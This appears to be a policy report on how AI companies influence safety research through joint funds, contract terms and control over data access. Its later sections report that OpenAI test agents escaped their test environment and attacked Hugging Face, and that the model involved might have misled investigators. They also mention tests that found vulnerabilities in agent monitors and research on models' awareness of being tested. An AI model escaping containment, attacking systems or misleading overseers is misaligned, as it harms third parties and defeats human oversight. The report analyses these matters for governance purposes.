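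| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Other |
| Morgan State University | How people do cybersecurity work with and without AI | Other |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and an uplift study on "ICS", probably industrial control systems | Other |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can do tasks that enable large-scale harm | Other |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer | Other |
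| University of Toronto | Sanctions as a way of regulating groups of AI agents | Other |

Two projects are about robustness and nine are about other frontier risks. None is clearly about deployment harms, and none is about a sponsor's decisions. The California project doesn't fit these categories well, because it seems to use AI against a biological threat instead of studying what AI can do. Faculty AI's project could count as either robustness or other frontier risks, since red teaming can reveal both weak safeguards and dangerous knowledge.

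None of the titles mentions synthetic content, although the fund had asked for proposals on it. It was the closest of the four subjects to a harm from deployed AI, because AI-generated images and text can spread misinformation. The proposals on it may have been weak, or a project with a general title may cover it.

The two robustness awards went to organisations outside academia. The four universities are studying biological threats, human performance in cybersecurity, agents that use computers and the behaviour of groups of agents. This round therefore gives almost no support to the product claim for university research.

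SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won funding again after producing tests with the fund's earlier support. Funding groups with a record of good work is sensible, but it is also how industrial selection proceeds, because a group that built one test with a sponsor's money has better evidence that it can build another.

### From an outside administrator to the companies' own forum

Management changed in the middle of the second round. The Meridian Institute wrote the cybersecurity call and took proposals until 20 January 2025, but the Frontier Model Forum made the awards in November. The Forum described the review as rigorous but did not name the reviewers in its announcement.

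The Forum's six board members work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which are Forum members, according to its annual report. Most work in policy or public affairs. Amazon and Meta have board seats even though they are not among the listed supporters of the fund, which the Forum manages.

The companies do not appear to have sought this arrangement, since Meridian was closing and somebody had to take over. According to an unofficial copy of its notice about the transfer, the AI Safety Fund presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage and said the Forum could match research spending to emerging safety priorities. That may well be true, because company staff often learn about new dangers before academics do, but the same staff also know which questions would embarrass their employers.

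Both rounds emphasise biological risk, dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour by AI, so the change of manager had no obvious effect on the second round's topics. Any effect would be easier to see in what the Frontier Model Forum asks for next. The Forum describes the fund as a $12 million initiative in its annual report, which would leave about $2.8 million after both rounds, and it plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". A narrow question helped the independent panel in the chip workers' case reach a finding against the industry, but that question was about the sponsors' own factories.

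### How the Alignment Project chose its projects

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, which helped raise the total to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

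UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Both are about what AI systems do. A study of why a company released a model early would have been out of scope, as would most research on bias or misinformation.

Within that scope, the institute did more than copy the companies' interests. In a post introducing its research areas, UK AISI wrote that it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". It also suggested that applicants look for ideas in problem lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. Google is not listed among the project's backers, so a company can influence what academics propose without paying anything.

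UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. "Actionable" includes how the research fits "industry or regulatory needs". Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with an expert. A panel that excluded those experts then judged the revised proposals.

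The same guidance lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. If those scores affect only how that funder spends its own money, they have limited effect on which projects go ahead. Suppose 60 projects pass the panel and each costs £450,000. A company with £5.6 million can pay for 12 of them. Even if it rejects 40, it can still choose 12 from the remaining 20, the other funders cover the rest, and all 60 go ahead. The company changes the outcome only if it likes fewer than 12 projects or if the other funders are just as selective. It would have much more power if a low score from one funder counted against a project with all of them, which the guidance does not rule out.

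Some funders attached their money to particular projects. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four one-year awards of $165,000 each under a programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. All four went to researchers in Canada.

OpenAI's contribution probably had little effect on the selection. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the grant did not influence the process and paid for more of the projects that had already passed review. The dates support this, since the institute planned to make its decisions in November 2025, three months before it announced OpenAI's money. Researchers who applied in September also could not have tailored their proposals to OpenAI as a funder. Neither point applies to Anthropic or Amazon, which were publicly listed as backers from the start.

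At the average award, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. In Holman and Bruner's model, public money amplifies a sponsor's choice of researchers. Here a public body chose first and OpenAI then added money, so the company amplified the government's priorities. OpenAI still judged those priorities worth supporting, and it had no obligation to back a fund on another subject.

OpenAI has its own staff do much of the work that needs its most advanced models and large amounts of computing power. It said it wanted independent researchers to contribute "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas", including some that would matter if today's methods stopped working. These ideas are unlikely to improve products quickly, but the division of labour gives outsiders less access to the systems whose dangers they are supposed to reduce.

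### Ten of the sixty projects

Public descriptions from the institute, CIFAR, Stanford and a German research institute cover ten of the 60 projects. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) describes one. The groups in this table therefore rest on short summaries as well as titles:

| Researchers | Subject | Group |
|---|---|---|
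| LawZero | A system that judges how reliable its information is and reasons in a form people can inspect | Other |
| Bergemann (Yale), Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Economic theory of incentives and information, applied to controlling AI | Other |
| Silverstein and Ganguli (Stanford) | A training method with more predictable results | Other |
| Jin (Toronto) | Mathematical guarantees for groups of AI agents | Other |
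| Kong (Alberta) | Whether further training can reliably correct misbehaviour | Other |
| Kahn (Toronto) | Physics data for testing theories of how models learn | Other |
| Jiang (Alberta) | How to estimate very rare failures, such as successful hostile prompts | Robustness |
| Van Roy (Stanford) | How training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Other |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari (Stanford) | What data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Other |
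| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | How to counter models' awareness of being tested | Other |

One project is on robustness and nine are on other model-level questions. For one of them, Jiang plans to use statistical methods for rare events to estimate very low failure rates. If a model fails once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations would miss the failure 99% of the time, but a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about ten failures daily. The results could help both a company improve a product and a regulator set a limit on dangerous failures.

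Silverstein and Ganguli's project has a commercial side too. They hope to steer training towards safer models, but they will also test whether their method speeds up training and improves performance. Bergemann and Morris come closest to studying how AI developers behave, because they want to design "rules of the game" around AI systems in use. But those rules would govern the AI's behaviour, and the project's summary does not mention how companies make decisions.

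Ten projects are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Even if ten of the 60 projects concerned developers' decisions, a random sample of ten would include none of them about one time in seven. The two questions in the call are better evidence than the sample, because a researcher who studies those decisions would see no obvious reason in them to apply.

Across both funds, three of the 21 projects are on robustness, 18 are on other model-level questions, and none are on deployment or developers. A broader definition of robustness could also include Apollo's monitors, the oversight of agent networks, Kong's corrective training and the work on honest preferences, all of which might improve a product. That would raise the robustness total to seven, or a third of the projects. Most of the awards went to research on alignment and dangerous capabilities, which counts against the product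 claim. The lack of deployment projects fits the laboratory claim, and the lack of projects on developers fits the narrower charge that companies avoid paying for scrutiny of themselves.

The alignment awards do not show that companies were acting against their own interests. When the project began, the UK government argued that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", by which it meant a lack of trust. The fund also offers venture capital for commercial alignment products.

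The UK government promised a second round of Alignment Project funding for the summer of 2026. UK AISI later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The first round is therefore the only evidence so far of what the fund supports.

Papers from the project may also leave out the companies that fund it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, but names none of the companies that pay into the project. An analyst who counted company-funded papers by their acknowledgements would probably class this one as public and charitable, although companies supplied at least a fifth of the fund. The paper examines a training method that OpenAI, one of the project's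 sponsors, has also investigated.

### Money from single companies

A company that pays alone can choose the subject itself. OpenAI's Superalignment programme of 2023 offered student fellowships alongside its mainly technical grants. In at least one case, Amazon took a different direction and joined the US National Science Foundation in funding university research on fairness in AI. Fairness is a deployment harm, so companies do sometimes pay for such work, even though that column is empty for the two joint funds.

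OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised a combined total of up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The full amount would be more than seven times the funding for the whole Alignment Project. "Resources" may include computing and access to models as well as cash, and the laboratory may do little of its work in universities. Still, a pledge of that size is strong evidence that these companies do not avoid severe risks altogether.

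Biosecurity is also a comfortable subject for these companies because, as with the chip makers' solvents, a company can respond to a bad result by fixing the problem, here with better safeguards, and go on selling its product. Better safeguards would be a less adequate response to a finding that two rivals had each shortened their biological testing to launch first.

### Doctoral students with several sponsors

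Company support for doctoral students is harder to classify than grants, because one student may have several funders. The acknowledgements of *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) include two examples. One author had a place at a British centre for doctoral training, a Google PhD Fellowship and a Canadian scholarship. Britain's engineering research council and the drug company AstraZeneca jointly funded another author's studentship in machine learning. Other authors had university or public support, and the team used a government-funded supercomputer.

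Funding from Google and AstraZeneca could have influenced the research in different ways. A fellowship can support a student whose subject is already settled, while a company that co-funds a studentship may have proposed the project. The acknowledgements do not show whether either company had any say in this paper, and the two students may have joined it for reasons unrelated to their funding.

In the paper's title, "reward alignment" means adjusting a model so that its outputs score well on a chosen measure, such as how closely a picture matches a description. The method might help make AI safer, but someone who counted titles containing "alignment" could mistake the paper for research on whether advanced AI follows human intentions.

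Centres for doctoral training teach groups of students together, and some British centres specialise in safe AI and have industrial partners. A partner might only give an occasional lecture, or it might propose a thesis and supply a second supervisor, so a centre's list of partners doesn't show how many thesis topics industry has set. For example, if a centre admits 12 students and two of its 20 partner companies each propose a thesis, industry has set a sixth of the topics. If all 20 companies only send speakers, industry may have set none.

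To judge these centres, an analyst would need to know each student's thesis topic, who first proposed it and who employs each supervisor. It would also help to know what the student planned to study before receiving the offer.

### What other funders choose

Public funders without company partners also support a lot of technical research. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, describes 15 projects, with budgets of up to £500,000, that look for mathematical ways to verify, understand and control AI. One studies how to extract knowledge from a model even when its answers might not reveal it. The projects would fall into the same category as most of the Alignment Project's awards, so company money is not needed to explain an interest in model-level questions.

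Company backing isn't needed to explain an interest in robustness, since a government worried about cyberattacks has its own reasons to want models that resist hostile prompts. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the institute's Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for work on AI security, including attempts to get around models' safeguards.

Deployment harms are more visible in public programmes. The UK AI Security Institute's first grant scheme funded 20 projects on "systemic" safety, which covers the risks that arise when hospitals, banks and energy networks rely on AI. The institute says more than 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications. A panel chaired by an executive of the security company NCC Group then assessed them, and the institute made the final choice.

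CIFAR's choice of research topics has varied with the programme. Its four projects in the company-backed Alignment Project are all mathematical or statistical. Elsewhere in its AI safety work, it has set up research networks on AI-generated evidence in the legal system and on linguistic inequality. The simplest explanation is that the Alignment Project's scope excluded such subjects. The companies joined a fund with that scope, although they may not have asked for the restriction.

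Charities are the most likely funders of research on AI developers' decisions. Open Philanthropy recommended $600,000 over three years for GovAI, which researches AI governance. The grant was for general support, so GovAI could choose its own questions. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* includes general support for Encode, a youth group that campaigns on AI policy. Neither grant is for a named study of a company's decisions, so a count of project titles would miss any such study that the money made possible.

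Even charities often prefer to fund research on governments. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call that closed in October 2026, offered around $10 million, roughly the size of the whole AI Safety Fund, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Its topics include how to verify international agreements, which could require information about AI companies but is mainly about states.

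These comparisons weaken the case against the companies, because developer-level research is also rare in the public programmes. Company secrecy may be part of the reason, since any funder will hesitate to support a study if the researchers cannot get the documents they need. The funders also overlap. The charity Schmidt Sciences, for example, pays into both joint funds and has separately given more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects. It has supported research by Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, who both advise the Alignment Project, and Bengio founded LawZero, which won funding from the project. Even without favouritism, money from different sources may support similar ideas when a few people advise, fund and carry out much of a field's research.

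### Rejected proposals and proposals nobody wrote

The Alignment Project turned down more than 740 applications, and the AI Safety Fund turned down about 90 in its second round. Their award lists do not include these proposals, so readers cannot tell from the lists whether reviewers rejected developer-level research or never received any.

If ten of 100 proposals to the AI Safety Fund had been about developers' decisions, a random draw of the 11 winners would have missed all ten about 29% of the time. The absence of winners on this topic would therefore be weak evidence of bias even if the fund had received ten such proposals. If it had received 40, a random draw would almost never have missed them all.

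Some funders publish more about their decisions. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund that backs AI safety work, accepted 159 of 825 applications in the 11 months to March 2024. Acceptance rates for each topic would be more useful. If a fund accepted 12% of robustness proposals and 2% of developer-level proposals of similar quality, its reviewers would need to justify the difference. If it accepted 12% of both but received only one developer-level proposal, the problem would have arisen before review, through the wording of the call or a shortage of researchers.

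Published grant lists can have gaps. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* notes that 25 grantees asked for anonymity and 13 asked for no public report. Those 38 grantees received about $1.3 million, more than a fifth of the fund's money for the period. Someone who planned to criticise a powerful company might have good reason to ask for either, so the missing grants could include some of the research that is hardest to find.

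Proposals that researchers never write leave no record. *Studying People to Study AI* argues that a narrowly technical call for proposals can keep some researchers from applying. Others may adapt their ideas to fit the call. For example, a professor who wanted to examine whether companies act on bad test results might instead propose to build a better test. The fund's reviewers would see a strong technical proposal and not know that the professor had wanted to study something else.

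A fund could test whether the usual wording of its calls discourages proposals about how AI developers behave. It could publish two calls with the same budget, deadline and reviewers, one limited to technical work on models and one open to any question about severe risks from AI, including developers' behavior. If the open call attracted many more proposals about developers, the usual wording was discouraging them. If it attracted hardly any, the fund would have to help train people to do that research before it could support much of it.

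## Contracts, publication limits and access to models

A call for proposals limits what researchers can propose, and the contract they sign afterwards can limit what they study next and what they publish. An unrestricted gift avoids most of these limits but does not give researchers access to a company's data, and many questions about AI companies depend on records that only the company holds.

### What a sponsor can control once research is under way

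Suppose a company pays a university to study how the company's chatbot responds to users in distress, and supplies records of real conversations. The contract would probably let the company read each paper before publication and ask for the removal of confidential information. The definition of "confidential" may matter more than the length of the review. If it covers everything the company supplies, the researchers might be able to publish their method but not how often the chatbot failed.

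Ownership clauses determine who can use the results. Sponsors often seek patent rights, but in AI safety, rights to the tests and software may matter more. If the sponsor owns a test that university researchers developed, the researchers may need permission to run it on a rival's chatbot or share it with colleagues who want to check the findings.

A termination clause lets the sponsor stop paying early, as drug companies did when they cancelled Winkle's contracts. A doctoral student whose funding can end on 90 days' notice has a reason to avoid research questions that would annoy the sponsor, even if the sponsor never complains.

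Seats on a steering committee give the sponsor a say in each new round of projects. If four academics and four company employees choose projects by majority vote, a study of whether the company knew about its chatbot's failures before launch needs at least one employee's vote, even if all four academics support it.

### Ten contracts with energy companies

*Big Oil Goes to College* (Washburn, 2010), a review for the think tank Center for American Progress, examined ten large research agreements between energy companies and American universities. The agreements involved up to 43 companies, 13 universities and two federal laboratories, and were worth $833 million over ten years. BP's $500 million for the Energy Biosciences Institute at the University of California, Berkeley, made up 60% of the total.

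Washburn, an investigative journalist, got most of the contracts through public records requests to state universities. Private universities usually keep such contracts secret, but Stanford released one after pressure on campus. Jeremiah Miller, a lawyer, checked each contract against 17 questions based on a Cornell faculty committee's work, and Sean O'Connor, a law professor, reviewed the analysis. They scored some clauses from 1 to 10. Washburn acknowledges that these scores are subjective and that, as far as she knew, no court had tested the contracts.

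| Finding | Contracts out of ten |
|---|---|
| University lacked majority control of the main governing body | 9 |
| Sponsors substantially defined the overall research agenda | 8 |
| Contract required independent peer review of proposals | 0 |
| Contract affirmed the university's right to publish | 9 |
| Contract limited publication delays to 60 days | 0 |
| Sponsors had strong exclusive commercial rights (a score of 8 or more) | 7 |
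| Researchers had strong rights to share results with other academics (7 or more) | 4 |

Washburn's summary also states that eight contracts let sponsors "fully control" the choice of proposals. The detailed findings report only that in those eight the university failed to keep majority control or to require impartial peer review. That need not mean full control, because a sponsor with half the votes can block a project but cannot approve one alone.

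Washburn accepts that funders commonly define the overall agenda. Four of the contracts also let the sponsors set the topics in every new round, while in five the two sides set them together. A sponsor that sets the topics can redirect a ten-year programme whenever its commercial interests change.

An academic majority did not guarantee independence either. In 2008 the Energy Biosciences Institute's executive committee had seven academics and one BP representative, but five of its members also led projects the institute funded. By September 2010, 10 of the 11 academics on a larger committee led such projects. Researchers in that position have a reason to keep the sponsor satisfied even if it has only one vote.

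Some agreements also weakened the right to publish by allowing delays. One in Colorado allowed up to 210 days, and one with Chevron allowed up to a year, including for student theses. Stanford's agreement with ExxonMobil and three other companies gave them 60 days to consider patents but set no maximum delay after that.

Several universities objected that the review ignored campus policies and customs outside the contracts. Stanford, for example, said it used an informal system of peer review. Administrators also argued that the public benefits when companies put money and expertise into alternative energy. Washburn replied that informal practices can change at any time. The contracts show what sponsors could do, but not how often they did it. These ten contracts were also exceptionally large. Most of the Google and Amazon awards to AI researchers are gifts without such clauses.

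### Safeguards and the case for short delays

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has recommended limits on sponsors' control. One of its 56 principles would cap publication delays at 30 to 60 days, according to the blog post *AAUP Chimes in on COI* (2014). Inside Higher Ed reports that the AAUP also wants faculty to have primary authority over their intellectual property. The AAUP's *Report on Academy-Industry Relationships Published in Book Form* adds that the recommendations cover conflicts of interest and grievance procedures, and that the same issues arise with government and non-profit grants.

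Washburn recommends that academics hold at least a majority, and preferably two thirds, of the votes on governing bodies, that independent experts review proposals, and that researchers be free to share results with other academics for non-commercial work. Washburn helped prepare the AAUP's draft report, so the two sets of recommendations are not independent.

Companies can reasonably ask for a short delay before publication. They may need to apply for a patent before a paper reveals the invention, and they want to check that the paper does not disclose confidential information they shared. The US National Institutes of Health considers 60 days long enough for both, so these reasons do not justify a delay of 210 days or a year.

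Security is probably a better reason than patents to delay publishing AI safety research. A paper that explains how to get weapon instructions from a chatbot could help attackers until the company fixes the fault. But waiting 60 days to publish a finding that the company ignored its own test results has no such security benefit. A contract could therefore allow delays for specific security flaws and require prompt publication of everything else.

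### What outsiders can study

Money cannot replace records that a company refuses to share. With a $1 million grant, a researcher could pay volunteers to use a chatbot and report how they felt. But the volunteers might differ from the people most likely to become dependent on it, and only the company can see how all its users behave over months. To find out whether a bad test result ever delayed a launch, a researcher would need the company's test results, its planned release dates and an account of who made the decision.

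The usual routes to an AI company's systems give researchers very different information:

| Route | What researchers get | Studies it allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Released models, at the normal price | Robustness, bias and dangerous answers | Other users' conversations and company decisions |
| Researcher schemes and computing credits | Usually the same models, at lower cost | Larger versions of the same studies | Usually the same records |
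| Models whose files anyone can download | A copy to examine and alter | Interpretability and retraining | Closed models and companies' records |
| Testing before release | Early versions, by invitation | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour | Usually the release decision |
| Review at the company | Internal systems, records or staff, by invitation | Safeguards and past incidents | Whatever the agreement excludes |

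OpenAI's research credits of up to $1,000 can pay for a useful study of robustness. If each answer costs two cents, a researcher can test a model on 1,000 hostile prompts 50 times each. The same credits would pay for only 50 runs of an AI agent if each run costs $20. In either case, the researcher would not learn how often real users send such prompts or how the company responded to earlier warnings.

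Some outside researchers get more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, with outside teams using their own methods. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. Each review took three weeks and found new vulnerabilities. This work comes close to developer-level research because it tests a company's own safeguards, but researchers need the company's permission to do it.

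Access to models and documents can shape research even when companies don't fund it. A professor with public funding can immediately study hostile prompts through a model's public interface, while a colleague with the same budget who wants to study how companies decide to release models may wait years for documents.

### How social media researchers lost access

Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that social media companies gave researchers extensive access to data in the mid-2010s and later withdrew much of it. The companies began restricting access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Meta eventually closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, and X ended affordable access for academics. X told some researchers to delete all the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

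The terms of access can also bias a study. Platforms typically require researchers to delete any post that the company has removed. If 50 of 1,000 posts are abusive and the company removes 40 of them, researchers who delete the same 40 will find 10 abusive posts among 960, or about 1% instead of 5%. An AI company could create the same problem by sharing only the conversations that passed its safety filters.

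Even willing companies may provide poor data. Researchers in Meta's Social Science One scheme waited almost two years for data, and discovered only after several papers had used the data that it left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was intentional, but the researchers had no independent data to check Meta's against.

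Meta also worked with academics on experiments around the 2020 US election. Every experimental design needed Meta's approval, an arrangement that the project's independent observer called "independence by permission". Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, and the team did not disclose them when it published the results. An AI company could similarly change a model's safeguards while outsiders were testing it.

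The companies' main defence is privacy, which platforms cite to justify the deletion rule and Facebook cited when it restricted researchers' data. This defence has some merit, because the Cambridge Analytica data came through an academic and conversations with a chatbot can be more intimate than public posts. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Facebook gave private companies less restricted data for free. The academics and Meta staff who ran the election study also defended its independence, noting that they had registered their plans in advance. Registration makes it harder to hide results, but it could not have revealed measures that Meta had not disclosed.

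### Investigating OpenAI at its own invitation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. Neither is a university, but the case shows what outsiders can learn about a failure when the developer cooperates. OpenAI did not pick only friendly reviewers, since Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had already published a 13-point list of matters to explore.

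*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received and whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

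The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how good its own investigation was and how it planned to prevent a repeat. The investigators also did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. Most of the permitted questions were therefore about the models, although the subject was a developer's failure, so readers could learn a lot about the agents but not whether OpenAI's managers had ignored a warning.

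OpenAI gave the investigators much more access than a public interface would have. Over three visits totalling six days, they spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

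How much the investigators learned depended on OpenAI's willingness to continue. By the end of the second visit, they had about 285 records. A later check by OpenAI suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied a larger set, which they estimate covered a bit over 90% of the agents' messages to one another. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the second visit, the investigators would have had to warn readers that they might have missed important events.

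The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, 400 times the maximum in OpenAI's research scheme. They spent much of this on having an OpenAI model analyse the records, because people could not have read them all in the time available. The same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. METR reports that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could afford to refuse a fee. Few university groups could do the same, and those that did would still rely on the company's computing.

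OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from the company.

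The investigators acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their concern resembles a grant holder's concern about the next grant, except that the company would be providing access instead of money.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public evidence for a risk report in May 2026. According to METR, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control. This arrangement protects researchers' conclusions better than giving companies a general right to edit, though a company can still weaken a conclusion by withholding the evidence for it.

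OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside investigation informed the company's own analysis. But outsiders could not check whether the investigators had received everything they needed. In September 2026, US Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had restricted the information available to the investigators (Blumenthal, 2026).

### Protecting testers and requiring access

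One proposal is a legal "safe harbour" that would protect researchers from company lawsuits and account closures if they follow agreed rules, such as reporting serious flaws privately first. Technology researchers have faced legal pressure before. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Facebook sued New York University's Ad Observatory for collecting data without permission, although the article they cite describes a threat to sue. Elon Musk did sue the Center for Countering Digital Hate after it used automatically collected data to report a rise in hate speech on Twitter.

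American researchers have only partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. That policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing the researcher's account, and it may not cover studies of bias or emotional dependence.

A safe harbour would make robustness and some deployment research less risky, but it would not give researchers access to internal documents. If testing models became easier while release decisions stayed secret, research could shift further towards the questions companies already support.

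Requiring companies to give researchers access would address that problem more directly. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a basis for obtaining data from large online platforms, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that its effectiveness remained to be seen. The Act was written for platforms and search engines, so it does not clearly give researchers access to an AI developer's unreleased models or safety decisions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects companies to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but leaves much room for disagreement about what is appropriate.

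Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that independent boards decide which researchers get data, and that researchers analyse sensitive records in secure facilities without taking copies. This would address the privacy objection without letting the company choose the researchers. They also propose that companies disclose their internal research after a set period, but warn that this could discourage companies from doing the research. For example, a company that expects to publish every study of emotional dependence may decide not to measure it. Requiring companies to take certain measurements would reduce this risk.

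For serious incidents, a government investigator could ask the questions that OpenAI excluded. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. They propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with organisations such as METR. In *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, MacKenzie describes a coalition that asked the government to investigate with support from independent auditors.

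Congress has not created such a body. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack as part of plans for a subcommittee investigation. By early December 2026, no major federal proposal to regulate the most advanced AI had become law. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not give academics a right to the underlying records. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers SB 813, a California bill on independent verification of AI systems.

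A federal investigator that could compel documents but had to keep them confidential would still leave university researchers dependent on the company's cooperation or the investigator's published account. To support research on how companies make release decisions, the law would also have to let independent researchers study at least some of the records after the investigation ended.
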